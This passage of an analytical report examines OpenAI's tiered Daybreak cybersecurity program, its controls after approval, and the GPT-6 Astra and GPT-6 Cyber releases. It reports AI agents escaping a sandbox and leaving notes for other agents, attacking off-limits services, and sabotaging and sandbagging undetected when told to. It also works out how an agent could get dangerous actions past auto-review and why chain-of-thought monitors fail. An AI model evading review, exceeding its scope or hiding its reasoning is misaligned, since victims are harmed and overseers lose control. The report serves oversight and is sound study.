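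Saini made a similar objection to the May version of Daybreak in *Security and Vendor response*, an essay for the open-source industry body OpenUK. He called OpenAI's approval discretionary and worried that the security industry in general was serving paying organizations first, even when fixing software that everyone uses. He thought Patch the Planet was the only part of Daybreak that gave new capabilities to open-source maintainers themselves, and he considered it small compared with the commercial tiers.

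*Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security, 2026), written about Anthropic's model, argued that a company's internal judgement should not be the only control on technology this powerful. It called for independent audits and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

OpenAI's main response to the problem of cost came on September 3, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support. The company wanted recipients to use the support within six months and gave priority to water systems, electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer would start in the United States and later extend to partner countries. Academic researchers were not listed, although some might qualify under the broader category of organizations with limited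 security resources.

The offer is substantial, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that it consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. A water utility with one overworked computer technician can't use the credits to hire someone to check and install the fixes. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that such organizations have long been short of staff, time and money.

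OpenAI addressed this partly through a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies, including schools, hospitals and utilities. The pilot gives an initial group Daybreak access, guided training and practical help. OpenAI had also offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says teams used this support to find and fix problems while the water systems kept running.

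OpenAI also reported that utilities serving more than half the US population attended a meeting that same week. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* noted that this figure covers the utilities that attended. The figure does not measure how many of them use Daybreak.

By August, OpenAI had committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security, and its Daybreak page still listed that figure in the autumn. OpenAI named Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients of an earlier $10 million credit program. All four are security companies, so open-source maintainers would benefit mostly through the companies' work on their projects.

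Credits lower the price of access but don't change the vetting. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. OpenAI also asks what the applicant's organization protects, which a water utility can answer more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small software library alone.

By September 3, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, far more than had access to Anthropic's Mythos models in June. With that many approvals, Daybreak was not limited to a short list of the largest companies. But OpenAI did not say how many of those approved were small, and the total is not enough to tell whether small applicants are as likely to be approved as large ones.

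Small organizations may also lose less from lacking direct access than the objection implies. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cited a Verizon report that found at least a fifth of the previous year's cyber incidents targeted companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers exploited a software vulnerability in only about a quarter of those attacks. Experts told Axios that many companies could protect themselves adequately with basic measures, such as limiting who can reach their data. A clinic can do that without Daybreak, and it benefits indirectly if its software vendor uses Blue to find flaws.

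The objection is stronger for people who do security work for a living. The freelance researcher can't apply for Red, however good her record is. A small vendor that fails to get into the partner program would have to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without the models those companies build into their products. OpenAI's credits are unlikely to help it, since they are mainly for essential services, nonprofits and open-source projects.

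## How use is controlled after approval, and whether vetting can replace refusals

Once the tester at the clinic software company has Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber will write almost any exploit she asks for, and it can't determine whose server she will use it on. In the August announcement, OpenAI listed five controls on access: identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use, and legal attestations, which are formal statements customers make about their work. Identity verification happens before the first prompt, but the other controls matter for as long as she has the model.

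Customers must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using the company's services to compromise the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of an information system. An intruder damages the integrity of a clinic's records by changing them, breaks their confidentiality by reading them, and makes them unavailable by crashing the server. The policy also forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. For example, a tester with permission to attack only a clinic's appointment page breaks the policy if she moves on to its payroll server.

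### What OpenAI enforces and what it recommends

OpenAI's systems can't check most of this, because permission to test a server usually exists in a contract that the model never sees. Some controls are therefore technical, some are rules that customers promise to follow, and some are only advice:

| Kind of control | Examples | If a customer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them; some blocks remain even in Red | The request meets standard safeguards or fails |
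| Agreed rule | Test only systems you own or have permission to test; internal work only; no resale | OpenAI can remove access if it finds out |
| Recommendation | Isolated test environments, a defined scope, automatic review of risky actions, human oversight | OpenAI has announced no penalty |

The internal-only rule relies partly on a technical control and partly on the company's promise to follow it. According to OpenAI's guide for organizations, a company can't enable Daybreak in its default API project and has to use a separate project reserved for its own security staff. This makes it harder to loosen the safeguards on existing traffic by accident. But if the company then connects that project to a public product, OpenAI can't tell from the setting alone that outsiders are sending the requests.

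OpenAI later made the technical controls somewhat stricter. With earlier models, an API request from an enabled project got the most permissive tier available unless the developer specified otherwise. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model released in the autumn, such requests get standard safeguards unless the developer asks for Daybreak, according to an OpenAI help page. This change makes a company's routine programs less likely to run with reduced refusals they don't need.

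### An approved user who misuses access

Suppose a tester whose employer has passed OpenAI's checks has a grudge against a hospital and asks for an exploit that works on its server. She probably knows how to make the request look legitimate. The attestations and the Cyber Abuse Policy may deter her, since OpenAI could trace the request to her employer. If they don't, OpenAI has to notice the misuse itself.

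OpenAI's April action plan describes monitoring that continues after a conversation ends. The company compares suspicious activity with information about known attackers and their methods to find malicious users and stolen accounts. In August, it was still working on improved monitoring for Daybreak and planned to introduce it in the following weeks, after the release of the more permissive model.

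OpenAI has some record of catching attackers this way. Nimmo (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies since February 2024, though these included networks engaged in scams and propaganda as well as hacking. In a case involving Korean-language malware, OpenAI disabled all the accounts involved, even though many of their requests were about ordinary tasks such as building browser extensions and fixing cryptocurrency wallets. The case shows that OpenAI can catch attackers whose individual requests look harmless, but it doesn't show how many OpenAI misses.

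Approved users are harder to monitor because exploit requests are part of their job. Suppose 20,000 people have access and 20 of them misuse it. If OpenAI's monitoring flagged 80% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else, it would flag 16 misusers and about 200 honest people, so more than nine in ten flagged users would be innocent. These figures are invented, but any monitor has this problem when misuse is rare and legitimate work looks similar.

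Mistaken bans can disrupt the work of the people flagged. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin reported in November that OpenAI had banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then restored the account after 11 days with an apology. A ban that long could outlast an entire break-in investigation. The outlet did not say whether the researcher had Daybreak access.

Monitoring also works better against a long campaign than against one good exploit. If the tester spends weeks using the model to move through the hospital's network, OpenAI has many chances to stop her. But if she develops an exploit on her own test server, as she is allowed to do, she can copy it and run it later from another computer, even if OpenAI has closed her account.

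### Customers whose prompts OpenAI does not keep

OpenAI's monitoring is also more limited when a business customer has zero data retention, because OpenAI is allowed to see less. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so customers have to request it separately.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI's existing safeguards check each interaction on its own. Suppose someone asks on Monday how the clinic software resets passwords, on Wednesday for a program that uploads files, and on Friday how to clear a server's logs. Each request could come from an administrator, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the same problem with requests that look like ordinary research until someone reads them together.

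Anthropic dealt with this through its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI is trying to find patterns of misuse without letting its staff read the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), dated August 19, previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the conversations on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

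If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how severe it is, but its staff don't see the conversations. The customer can investigate the alert and choose to share the evidence, for example to appeal a decision. This works well if one of the customer's employees misuses its access, because the customer can read the full record. It works less well if the customer itself is the attacker, since OpenAI would have to act on a brief alert while the customer controls the evidence.

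By late November, OpenAI generally required Private Safety Processing for customers who combined zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber. Its guides did not list the same requirement for the August model.

### A stolen account

A thief who takes over the tester's account inherits her history. If she requests exploits every day, the thief's requests may not look unusual.

OpenAI's main protection is secure login. The hardware-key rule for individuals and single sign-on for Red organizations should stop most phishing. They do less to stop malware on a tester's laptop from sending requests after she has logged in.

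API keys are another weak point. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify its owner, and anyone who copies it may be able to use it. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys with their code. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the customer has listed, so a thief elsewhere could not use the key. The onboarding guide doesn't mention this requirement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, although a stolen key could do similar damage.

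Customers can limit the damage from a stolen account by enabling Daybreak for as few people and projects as possible. If only a company's tester has Red, someone who steals the web designer's account gets a model that still refuses nearly all advanced requests. OpenAI tells administrators to leave Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turn it on only for particular roles.

### A model that exceeds its instructions

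Vetting users does not prevent a model from attacking a system they never mentioned. The Hugging Face breach was the most serious case. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also found its models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a model Meta was developing hacked another organization's system after a testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access.

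For Daybreak customers, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and a feature called auto-review. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files an AI agent can change and what it can connect to. By default, Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the user's workspace or runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

People soon tire of approving such requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. Others switched to full-access mode, which removes the sandbox.

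Auto-review gives the decision to a second AI agent. Suppose the tester asks Codex to attack a copy of the appointment software, and Codex proposes downloading a tool from an unfamiliar website. It sends the proposal to the reviewer with a short record of the conversation and what it has done so far. The reviewer considers what she asked for and how much harm the action could cause, then approves or denies it. After a denial, Codex has to find a safer method or ask her, and it must not use a workaround to get the same result.

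Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where no review was necessary. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. With manual approval, it would have interrupted people 720 times.

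In tests on invented dangerous actions, the reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent moved data, weakened security or did something irreversible. Other tests used prompt injection, in which text from an outside source tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions. The reviewer denied 99.3% of the resulting attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data.

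A persistent agent could still get a dangerous request approved. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. If each dangerous request had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, an agent that made three in a row would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one approved. If it mixed them with harmless requests, it could make ten before Codex stopped it, and the chance would rise to about 64%. Real attempts would not be independent, and most agents do not behave this way, but in July OpenAI had agents that kept looking for another way in.

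The reviewer also checks only actions that need approval, so it can miss harm that an agent does inside the sandbox or through a connection the sandbox already allows. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a server meant to supply their software, so auto-review might never have examined the crucial steps. The reviewer does not see the agent's private reasoning either, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless.

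Penetration testers may also find auto-review awkward because it is designed to block searches for passwords and login tokens, which a tester may legitimately want the model to do. The reviewer takes explicit instructions into account, and organizations can change its policy. But the customers who use the most dangerous model have the strongest reason to loosen this check.

In August, OpenAI changed the Codex app's defaults to steer Daybreak customers from full-access mode towards auto-review, but did not require them to use it. It also recommended keeping security work away from production systems and the open internet, and specifying which systems and actions the user has authorized.

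OpenAI is stricter with its own staff than with Daybreak customers. It requires Codex to run in a sandbox inside the company and lets it connect only to expected websites unless someone approves another. Daybreak customers can impose similar limits on their employees through settings that individual users can't override, but they don't have to, so an approved customer can currently run GPT-5.6-Cyber with unrestricted internet access. Requiring these limits would make some testing less convenient, but OpenAI could make exceptions for customers who need them.

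### What vetting can replace

Refusals apply to every request, whoever sends it, so they would hinder both a tester with a grudge and a thief using a stolen account. Vetting mainly helps screen out dishonest applicants. It can also deter applicants who seem honest from misusing the model, because they know OpenAI has their details, but it can't stop a thief or an agent that exceeds its instructions.

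But refusals stop honest people too, and vetting supplies facts that the prompt lacks, such as who the tester works for. Replacing refusals with vetting seems a reasonable trade-off for a small number of well-run security teams, with good monitoring and isolated test machines.

Relying on vetting instead of refusals becomes less reasonable as OpenAI approves more customers. If the share who misuse the model or lose their accounts stays the same, doubling the number of customers doubles the number of failures. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces by early September but did not say how many had Red. That number matters because a Blue customer's model still refuses most of the advanced work, so vetting replaces far fewer refusals.

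### The case for equipping defenders first

OpenAI accepts some of this risk because it thinks waiting would be worse, which is its "defender's window" argument. It thinks defenders' advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking. If so, it is better to fix a flaw now than after criminals have an equivalent tool.

The Next Web called this a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, because nobody can prove that the window closed at the right moment. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the argument behind it can be partly tested. Researchers can measure how long freely available models take to match GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test such as ExploitGym, and how long software companies and their customers take to install fixes. If those models caught up within weeks, or fixes took years, the window would be of little use.

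The evidence on how quickly others catch up varies by skill. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, who organized the open letter on Fable, found no risk in Amazon's research that other public models didn't already pose. Stamos now works for an AI security company, but Anthropic's tests on weaker models gave a similar result. Attackers therefore already had equivalent models in June for finding flaws and writing simple demonstrations, and refusing such requests mainly hurt defenders.

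His exception was fully autonomous attack chains, which are closer to the work Daybreak Red supports. Attackers still lack a tool for these, so the case for giving defenders a head start is strongest here. The case for caution is also strongest here, because a leak or theft would give attackers a capability they don't have.

A head start also helps only if people fix what the models find. The best public figures come from Patch the Planet, the open-source repair program. Between August 11 and November 5, its totals rose by 1,197 issues, 416 patches and 329 accepted patches. If the totals on the two pages were counted the same way, the program found problems almost three times as fast as it wrote patches. But accepted patches rose from 17% to 23% of all issues, so repair work was becoming more effective while the backlog grew.

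The figures support the critics' point that finding flaws outpaces repairing them, but they aren't a reason for defenders to stop looking. The flaws were there before the program found them, and a maintainer who knows of 50 can fix the worst five first. The figures do undermine the idea that a better tool for finding flaws is enough. A clinic with no technical staff could run the vulnerable appointment software for years after the company publishes a patch. For such a product, an extra tester with GPT-5.6-Cyber may help less than an engineer who writes fixes and gets clinics to install them.

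### What outsiders can check

There appears to be no public report of an approved Daybreak user using the program's models to attack someone. After several months of use, that is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the controls work, because a victim would seldom know which model had helped write an exploit and OpenAI has not said how many Daybreak accounts it has closed for misuse.

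Outsiders can't check the expected benefits either. The Next Web pointed out that hundreds of OpenAI's kernel findings were waiting in a disclosure process that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI has good reason to keep details of unfixed flaws secret, and publishing its exact fraud checks would help impostors. But attackers would gain little if it published how many applicants it rejects, how many accounts it suspends, how many suspensions it reverses, and how long reported flaws take to get fixed.

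An independent audit, like the one Schneier on Security proposed for Anthropic's model, could go further. OpenAI let outside researchers examine sensitive records after the Hugging Face breach. A similar team could check whether a sample of approved Red customers were who they said they were, whether they had permission to attack the systems they targeted, and whether OpenAI's monitors detected attacks made without permission.

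## September to December 2026: stronger models and a third level of approval

In August, Daybreak Blue gave its customers lighter safeguards on OpenAI's flagship general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, OpenAI had released stronger general models, but most Blue customers could use them only with the same safeguards as the public. Anyone who wanted lighter safeguards on these models needed Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model for security work, required another approval on top of Red.

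### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had partly paused work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Sol had stayed below Critical partly because it never completed an exploit chain in OpenAI's browser tests. Astra completed one in an assessment led by human experts. It found new flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. The attack therefore got through the browser's outer sandbox, unlike the V8 chain OpenAI reported in August. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user account to root, the account with complete control.

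Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known V8 flaws into exploits. OpenAI was concerned that material from the public test might have gotten into the model's training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still ran code of its choice far more often than Sol, using far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain.

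Irregular, an outside laboratory, also saw a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set based on real systems, while Sol solved 34.

The first part of the Critical definition requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's main examples were one browser and one operating system, so it might have been able to defend a High rating. By choosing Critical, OpenAI committed to stronger safeguards, including for its own staff's use of the model.

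### Why OpenAI could release it

OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now adequate for a Critical model and released Astra on September 3. The company had considered two ways the model could cause severe harm: an attacker could use it, or it could attack something without being asked to.

OpenAI relied more than before on the model's own refusals to stop attackers. On a set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by almost four fifths. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar set of prompts that OpenAI's attacking models had written to defeat earlier models, so those models would be expected to do worse on them. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the test fairer,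 though not fully representative of new attacks. The classifiers around the model were off for that test, so a real attacker would also have to get past them.

OpenAI trained Astra to respect limits and avoid unauthorized actions, then tested whether it did. One test began just after auto-review, the second agent that checks risky actions, had denied a request. The model could stop, look for a safer method, retry a similar command or exploit a badly configured system to avoid the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the denial. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

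Because of Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI added a monitor for all outside use of the model that involves tools, such as running commands or browsing. The monitor checks both the model's actions and its chain of thought. If it detects a possible unauthorized action, ChatGPT or Codex may ask the user to review it, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

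The monitor is less reliable when the model's reasoning reveals less, and Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text, and most of these results come from tests where people had told it to evade detection.

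This makes the simulation harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less instead of behaving better. The auto-review test is stronger evidence because it measures what the model did after the denial.

Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers had found Astra exceeding its permitted scope. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other programs depend on, so it can spread far beyond its first target. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to warn that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting.

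OpenAI's case for release was therefore stronger on misuse, which can succeed only if several independent safeguards fail, than on unauthorized actions, where it relied heavily on the model behaving well in tests. Outsiders also learned little about the government's role. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, but declined to explain what that involved.

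### What the public version refuses

The public version of Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but it refuses more advanced requests, such as proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. The tester at the clinic software company can use Astra to find the missing check on the appointment page and write the code for it. Astra would probably refuse to write the script that proves one patient can read another's record, although she might want that script to test her patch.

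OpenAI intended to give some defenders more access. It first let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work and planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organizations would get GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers following "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities before wider release. A few days may be enough to scan a codebase, but the clinic software company would need longer to write and test a patch and get hundreds of clinics to install it.

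### Who could use which model in late November

OpenAI kept releasing models through the autumn. It added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on September 22, and published OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. On a help page current on November 30, OpenAI set out how its safeguards applied to each model. "Reduced refusals" is its term for the lighter restrictions that approved customers receive:

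| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organizations approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
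| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, only for customers who already had access |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals for every Red organization |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

Because of the exception in the second row, two people with the same Blue permission can get different answers from the same model. Suppose the clinic software company has Red approval but gives Red only to its tester. A programmer there who has Blue can use GPT-6 Astra with reduced refusals, and may get the script that shows whether the patch works. A freelance researcher with Blue, or a programmer at a company that has only Blue, gets the public safeguards.

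This makes some sense, because OpenAI has already checked the company more thoroughly, and the company can give its programmers a stronger model without also giving them one trained for exploit work. But it means people get an advantage because of where they work. The freelance researcher can't apply for Red, so the strongest models with reduced refusals that she can get under OpenAI's ordinary rules are those in the first row.

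Around November 21, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red customers and said on the page that it was working on extending them to Blue customers. By November 30, it had added the exception for Blue users in Red-approved organizations and removed the statement about extending reduced refusals to Blue customers in general.

Riley (2026) had reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* on November 5 that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organizations and to individual researchers. The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI could have invited selected people into an early program that its general rules don't cover. But a freelance researcher who followed the published rules would still have had no such access almost three months after Astra's release.

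OpenAI did not explain on the help page why it held back these models, but its tests suggest a reason. It noted that Astra's results in the private V8 test, where the model built exploits and discovered zero-days in the process, reflected the capabilities available with Daybreak Blue's lighter safeguards, not the public configuration. Sol had also been good at V8 exploits through Blue, but it was a weaker model with a lower rating. Offering Astra to every Blue customer would have given much more offensive capability to people whom OpenAI had checked less thoroughly.

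The drawback is that many defenders now work with models some way behind the best ones. This fits poorly with OpenAI's "defender's window" argument for getting the strongest tools to many defenders quickly. OpenAI could answer that public Astra still finds and patches flaws for everyone, so defenders lose mainly the ability to prove that a flaw is exploitable. That matters less to a programmer fixing her own code than to a researcher who has to convince a sceptical vendor.

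Customers who used Daybreak through Amazon's cloud were further behind. In late November, OpenAI listed Amazon Bedrock model names for only the two August Daybreak models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### What GPT-6 Cyber can do

On November 5, OpenAI released its fourth security model of the year, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for authorized vulnerability research. OpenAI rated it Critical, like Astra but unlike GPT-5.6-Cyber.

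Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) and Riley give these results from OpenAI's tests:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% | 48.5% |
| Working exploits for Linux vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | 948 |
| Runs in which the model attacked an off-limits service | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 5.51% | 0.07% |

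GPT-6 Cyber succeeded about 50% more often than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym. The results also include a numerical score for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the text of OpenAI's August announcement had only ranked. These scores can't be compared with GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% from June, because OpenAI has since rebuilt the benchmark.

On Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 55% of them, more than five times as many exploits as Sol produced with the same software around it. The gain over GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model Red customers were using, could be much smaller, because GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra exploit training and Sol is a general model.

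In an early search of Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity, and produced a test to reproduce each one. This count is better evidence than most that AI companies published during the year, because Mozilla develops Firefox and rated the flaws itself. It began issuing fixes soon after it received the findings.

Bot Mutiny adds that the model showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought. Such findings are useful because maintainers with a long backlog often leave minor bugs for later, and an attacker who recognizes that one of them is serious has an unpatched flaw to exploit.

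GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over Astra is less clear. OpenAI reported that it beats Astra on most security tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, which also tested both models, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. The Critical rating is also based on the expert-led tests, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the best-defended systems could still withstand these models at least some of the time.

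Red customers can also use Astra with reduced refusals. If Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are close in skill, a penetration tester would choose GPT-6 Cyber mostly for long jobs, and perhaps because it refuses less, as GPT-5.6-Cyber refused less than Sol.

### Training the model to stay within scope

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber's ability to respect limits as one of its main improvements, describing it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Penetration testers normally agree on a scope with the system's owner, listing what they may attack. The July breach had shown that a model could ignore such limits when its task was hard enough.

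OpenAI measured this with the ExploitGym Honeypot test. The model gets a difficult exploitation task in an environment full of supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking one of them counts as a violation. OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Cyber without the safety instructions it gets in normal use and found violations in 0.07% of graded runs. With the instructions, OpenAI found none.

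The size of the improvement matters because security work can involve many agents at once. About 1,200 agents used the secret message board before the Hugging Face breach. If that many agents behaved as the models did in the test without safety instructions, about 66 agents running GPT-5.6-Cyber would go out of bounds, compared with about one running GPT-6 Cyber. A security team can investigate one alert much more easily than 66, but even one agent out of bounds can be too many, since in July agents left notes that helped others follow them.

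The 5.51% also shows that the model OpenAI gave Red customers in August sometimes attacked systems outside its task, at least under these artificial conditions. Outsiders hadn't known this rate, because in September OpenAI had reported 56% for Sol in a similar test but gave no figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two percentages probably come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that the extra training made such attacks ten times rarer.

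It is uncertain how well the result applies to real work. In the honeypot test, OpenAI knows exactly which services are off-limits. A real agreement with a clinic might allow an attack on "the appointment system" without mentioning that this system shares a login service with payroll. A model trying to stay within scope would still have to decide whether the login service is included, and even careful human testers would stop and ask.

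Scope training also does not solve the problem of dishonest customers. If the tester with a grudge listed a hospital's server as her authorized target, a model that always stayed within scope would still attack it.

### A further approval for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small, selected group of Red customers, through Codex and the API. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributed the restriction to concern that malicious users could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

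Turning on Red does not give an administrator access to the model, and choosing "Daybreak Red" in an API request does not switch the request to that model. For API access, OpenAI also requires a list of registered network addresses by default.

OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks, and on the same day it began giving them all access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. If OpenAI keeps to this plan, the extra approval will be needed only briefly, until the whole tier gets GPT-6 Cyber. It was still in force on November 30.

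Other developers also started with small groups. In September, according to Riley, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. In October, Anthropic divided its own program into three levels.

Automated systems monitor approved customers' API traffic to GPT-6 Cyber for suspicious activity. OpenAI describes these checks on a page for developers as applying to API models that it rates High or Critical. When activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the case. Customers who believe the suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

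If a company labels each user's requests with an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user whose requests were flagged, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organization. Adding identifiers is a small job compared with the risk that one tester's flagged exploit could cut off everyone trying to remove an intruder during a break-in.

OpenAI also advises developers who build their own security agents to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out, and to block actions if the check is unavailable. This is sound advice for a model that may go out of bounds once in more than a thousand runs, but a customer can still build an agent without such a check.

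### Reduced refusals become something users switch on

After an administrator enables Daybreak, each user of a newer version of the Codex app must still turn on a switch that is off by default. Command-line users can type "/daybreak" or change a setting. The API has followed the same principle since GPT-6.1 Terra. Older models behave as before in programs without a switch.

The tester therefore writes ordinary code with the public safeguards on, and loosens them only when she starts an attack on her test server. An agent that makes a mistake during ordinary coding is then less likely to do something dangerous. The switch offers little protection against a thief who has taken over her account, since the thief can turn it on too.

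It also adds another possible reason for the model to refuse her request. The cause could be the switch, the administrator's settings, the wrong project, a model that her tier does not cover, or a limit that applies even in Red. OpenAI gives organizations a checklist for finding the cause and warns that a refusal does not by itself prove that access is missing.

By late November, OpenAI was presenting Daybreak as a set of security products that included the approval tiers. It recommended a Daybreak plugin for Codex as the easiest way to start. The plugin has two components. Daybreak Defense Factory continuously scans code, investigates findings from a company's other security tools and prepares patches for a person to review. Daybreak Red Team supports authorized security assessments. In September, Forlini (2026) had reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that OpenAI would pair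 the new model with a security product, much as it had paired its GPT models with ChatGPT. The plugin may be that product.

OpenAI describes Blue and Red as the way to get fewer refusals for security work outside the plugin. This suggests that a company could use at least some of the plugin without approval, which would help small teams that want their code scanned and patched but don't need to write exploits.

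OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than nine months after the model's first preview. OpenAI tells customers who still use it to move to the most capable security model available to them, which for those with Red approval is at least GPT-5.6-Cyber. Customers who passed the stricter checks in the spring but never obtained Red approval will have no specialized model in the API unless they get that approval by the removal date.
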